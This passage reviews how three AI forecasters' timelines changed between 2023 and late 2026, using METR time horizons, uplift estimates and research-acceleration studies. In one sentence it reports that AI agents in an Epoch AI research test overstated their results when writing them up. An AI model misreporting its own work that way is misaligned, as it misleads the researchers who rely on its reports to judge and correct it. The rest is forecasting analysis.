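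A commenter arguing from the viewpoint of *AI 2027* offered two replies. The first was that agents trained in enough different environments might learn a new job from the material in front of them, keeping notes as they go. The second was that a large group of agents could work out which skills it lacked and build training for those skills, and so learn faster than people even if it needed a thousand times as much data. The commenter granted that this wouldn't work for a skill like winning a war, since one can't send a thousand copies to a thousand different wars. In his post, Patel had already rejected the broader hope that automated researchers would solve the problem. He found it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover what human researchers have sought for most of a century.

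Kokotajlo includes in-context learning in his list of agency skills, so he and Patel may largely agree on which skills AI lacks. But they disagree about whether AI can help develop those skills before it has them.

### Work that a computer can check and work that it can't

The longest projects agents have finished are in fields where a computer can check the result. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, and the agents put it in a form that a computer could verify line by line.

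This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents fail at any long task. But the project is also close to ideal for Bob to take over from Alice, because everything the agents have established is in the code and the proof checker has verified it. Ruthenis had excluded mathematics for roughly this reason. The 11 days of work by dozens of agents also don't amount to an 11-day horizon in METR's sense, since many of the agents could work on separate parts at once.

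Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

OpenAI's data on its own staff's work lie somewhere in between. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Doubling the overall rate in seven months is fast, but 46% seems low for tasks of this length if the company's best agents can do a week's work, as they supposedly can.

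The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) emphasizes this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimated METR-style horizons for the newest models from their scores on other benchmarks and compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. His estimate for September 2026 was 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

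The ratios exaggerate the gap somewhat. They fell to 33 and 41 when Naam used the same models on both sides. His benchmark figures also extrapolate well beyond the range that METR considered reliable, and real research includes some tasks that nobody could complete as requested, while METR tries to screen out such tasks. Still, a gap of more than thirtyfold is far too big to be statistical noise, and METR had warned of something like it. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when scoring is holistic instead of automatic. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

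METR's November update tested judgement more directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result has much to do with how long a model can keep working, since grading an argument needn't take long.

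In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the agents had not seen. Given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

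These agents could run a research project from start to finish, but the research was poor. That counts against Kokotajlo's guess that AI lacked new ideas because it couldn't keep itself going, though two small studies can't settle it. The agents in Epoch AI's test also overstated their results when they wrote them up, and a researcher who doesn't admit that an idea has failed has little reason to look for a better one. On Kokotajlo's broad definition, that is still a lack of agency, but a longer time horizon wouldn't necessarily fix it.

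## How have the three forecasters changed their views since?

Cotra and Erdil both expect powerful AI sooner than they did in 2023. In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, and in 2026 he moved it earlier again, so it is now close to where it started. For much of that time he relied heavily on time horizons, but in August 2026 his team switched to a measure it liked better.

### Kokotajlo's medians

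Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 from 2022 until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his main reason, an argument by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. They estimated when AI would reach top scores on existing benchmarks, then added time for the gaps between benchmarks and real jobs.

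*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI rapidly improving itself during 2027. When it was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast was already 2028, though he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its peak. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one co-author said the team also kept the date because changing it would have been annoying.

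By August 2025 his median for AGI was the end of 2029. In December his team released the AI Futures Model, which first forecasts the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Newspapers reported that his forecast had moved later, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* appeared shortly before he began to move it earlier again.

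| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly sooner than in April |
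| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

Part of the delay is hard to see because the milestone changed. An AI that can do virtually all cognitive work can also write code, so AGI can't come before the Automated Coder. Going from a forecast of AGI at the end of 2029 to one of an Automated Coder in late 2029 therefore probably meant expecting AGI later.

### Must time horizons grow faster than exponentially?

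When METR published its time horizon graph in March 2025, Kokotajlo argued that the trend would eventually have to become faster than exponential. He imagined an AI that could reliably do tasks that take a professional ten years but not tasks that take 160 years. On an exponential trend, closing that gap would require four more doublings, each taking as long as the last, which he found implausible.

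He explained this in terms of skills. If an AI can do tasks only up to a certain length, it must lack some skill that only longer tasks need. He thought an AI needs far more new skills to go from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks than from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. If it gains skills at a steady rate, each doubling of task length should therefore take less time than the one before. This expresses his claim about agency in numbers, because it assumes that AI will eventually have all the skills that long tasks require.

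Kokotajlo suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the previous one. If the first takes four months, all the doublings together take

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon would become infinite after 40 months, meaning the AI could do a task of any length as well as people can.

Other commenters objected that horizons are ill-defined for very long tasks. Nobody can time a professional on a 160-year project, and work on that scale takes organizations whose members specialize and replace one another. Kokotajlo admitted that the discussion had made him less confident in the conceptual argument. It is also unclear whether the list of extra skills runs out as he supposed, since a one-day task doesn't test the ability to learn how a particular company works over several months.

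METR's data show a shorter doubling time for models released since 2023, which could reflect either steady acceleration or a one-time speedup.

### Why his team gave time horizons less weight

In April 2026, time horizons were still the main input. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists several reasons for moving Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

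A rough calculation shows how much such choices matter. Suppose an agent must go from an 80% horizon of one hour to one working year, or about 2,000 hours, which takes 11 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the total is 44 months. If the first takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, the total is 27 months. Requiring three working years instead of one adds about six months in the first case and two in the second. The result therefore depends mostly on how the doubling time changes, which people disagreed about.

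In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged that nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would, and that different assumptions about the curve led to vastly different dates. The team added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those companies' software engineers. It gave uplift the most weight.

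The simple version of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder milestone, and five months for (uplift − 1) to double. Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of 1x means that AI isn't helping at all. The calculation is then

log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings

At five months each, these take about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

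The weak point of the calculation is its starting value. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The same calculation gives 33 months with 1.2x and 44 months with 1.04x. But Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 4x in an April survey. With that value and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the team derived from Anthropic's surveys, the calculation gives only nine months.

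The surveys also show how uncertain the doubling time is. Uplift apparently rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo accepted that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that this would distort the trend only if the bias had grown significantly. He chose a five-month doubling time partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

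A commenter on the update raised a more basic objection. Speeding up human coders produces nothing if there are none, so uplift may not show when a company could do without them. This matters for the argument about agency because a time horizon measures, if imperfectly, what an agent can do on its own, while uplift could grow a great deal with people still choosing each task and checking the results. The team's full model includes the share of coding tasks that AI can automate, but the team has to infer from uplift how close that share is to 100%.

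Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave roughly the same date. But he had picked the inputs to all of them, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, and the team conceded that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

He also compared events with *AI 2027*, in which the Automated Coder arrives about 1.75 years after publication. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that quantitative progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, then later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive about 2.3 years after publication, in the summer of 2027.

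### The November 2026 revision

Kokotajlo's August forecast lasted less than three months. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

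In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put progress five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance.

Their new forecasts concern the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. He and all his co-authors, including Lifland, now thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed things down. In April, Lifland's median for the less demanding Automated Coder had been mid-2030. The team also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

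That is a large revision to base mainly on one investigation. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks put the speedup between 1.1x and 2.9x, and that adding other labs' models lowers METR's estimate to 1.4x. Many of the tasks behind METR's estimate had clear answers, so it may not hold for messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. Lifland and colleagues had no firm explanation for why their model had been so wrong.

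One of the simple methods behind the new forecast extrapolates research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running, but none extrapolates time horizons. Erdil said in 2023 that AI would lack research taste, and Kokotajlo answered that AI could speed up research without it.

### Cotra

In early 2025 Cotra shortened her timeline because agents' performance on tasks that take a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. Useful personal assistants had still not appeared, which was consistent with her argument in the dialogue that impressive abilities take a long time to become working products.

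Cotra then underestimated progress again. In January 2026 she predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. If GPT-6 Astra can finish a task that takes a person a working week, its time horizon is about 40 hours.

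Cotra's current forecasts are hard to compare with her 2023 median of 13 years because she now forecasts different milestones. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) warned that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. She counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. An AI could meet that standard and still be unable to do many other remote jobs.

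Cotra's latest statement, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), came the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which she had not worked on or seen in unredacted form. She argued that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than that. Progress comes from both more training compute and better software, so if compute grows no faster than before, software must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She used a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup is uncertain.

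Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times faster requires speeding up labour 4 to 9 times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate for today to around 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

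Her estimate depends heavily on the first number, the 2x overall acceleration. She goes from that to between 2.5x and 3x for software, which implies that software normally accounts for half to two thirds of progress. If the true acceleration is METR's lower estimate of 1.4x, software improves 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast and researchers speed up only about threefold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That would be much closer to the 2x that Kokotajlo estimated for coding in August.

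In 2023, Cotra thought it might well take ten years to get from GPT-4 to an AI that could work as an OpenAI engineer at ten times human speed. She later called METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and wrote that if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation is superintelligence within a year. She was describing what the evidence implies at face value rather than giving her own median.

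### Erdil

Erdil cut his median from 40 years to 30 and said that coherence and agency had improved roughly on trend. The revision was small given how quickly agents were improving, but his long timeline had never depended mainly on agents staying weak. In 2025 he left Epoch AI and co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that year that he still expected AGI to take about three more decades.

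One of Erdil's arguments was that software alone probably can't drive a takeoff. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have to keep finding more efficient methods, each making the next easier to find, until efficiency had risen by many orders of magnitude. He doubted that the process would go that far without more computing power and more real-world data.

He also appealed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while mathematical ability has had very little time to evolve. AI's success at mathematics and programming may therefore be a poor guide to how soon it will master everything else. Long-horizon agency could fit into either category, because planning a software project is a recent activity but animals have pursued goals in a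 changing world for a very long time.

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, discussed these questions with Kokotajlo in late November 2026, with Patel moderating. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. In the original dialogue, his median for the automation of remote jobs was forty years away, in 2063. If full automation includes physical work, his median for remote jobs can hardly be later than 2040 now, so he has brought it forward by at least 23 years.

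Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. In odds, Kokotajlo is at least four times as confident as Erdil, compared with 16 times in 2023 on whether AGI would arrive by 2027. The questions are not identical, but the gap seems to have narrowed. Their medians are still far apart, since Kokotajlo expects the automation of AI research in about a year and Erdil expects full automation in about 14 years.

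Erdil attributes most of the remaining disagreement to the possibility of a takeoff driven by software alone. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated AI research. He made much the same argument in 2023.

Erdil predicts that in 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots to do simple chores at roughly human speed. Cotra's transfer test from 2023 was harder in one respect, because it allowed only about an hour of practice, while the AIs Erdil predicts might need much longer to beat a game.

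### The 2023 expectations and what happened

Kokotajlo's scenario from the dialogue got the order of events roughly right but was too fast. It had a model using a screen, mouse and keyboard in early 2024, and Anthropic released one that October. It had general-purpose agents working in the background by autumn 2024, but coding agents took off only during 2025. By autumn 2025, it had millions of people treating agents as coworkers and the agents learning continually from their jobs. Coding agents became hugely popular by early 2026, but Patel was still complaining in December 2025 that models couldn't learn on the job.

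The scenario's later stages are further behind. In the scenario, AI does nearly all the research at its developer by early 2026 and becomes superintelligent that autumn. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them, and Kokotajlo now expects full automation of AI research in 2027. He had described the scenario as slightly faster than his median, so some delay was to be expected.

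Erdil's timelines for the specific achievements he named were too long. He thought AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and it reached that standard in July 2025, after less than two. He also thought a single lab might take in around $30 billion a year within ten years. The AI Futures Project put Anthropic's annualized revenue in the $10 billion range in April 2026, growing tenfold a year. Even at the five-to-sevenfold growth the team assumed in August, it would reach $30 billion around the end of 2026. But Erdil mainly expected that an AI industry of this size would be valuable without transforming the economy, and so far he has been right.

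Most other forecasters also expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

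Kokotajlo's median forecast in the dialogue was four years, or November 2027. A later date wouldn't prove him wrong, because he gave that a 50% chance. His forecasts from August 2025 to August 2026 implied that it would probably take longer than four years. His team's latest estimate is a 35% to 65% chance that all white-collar work will be automated before 2028, which makes the odds of meeting his original date roughly even again.
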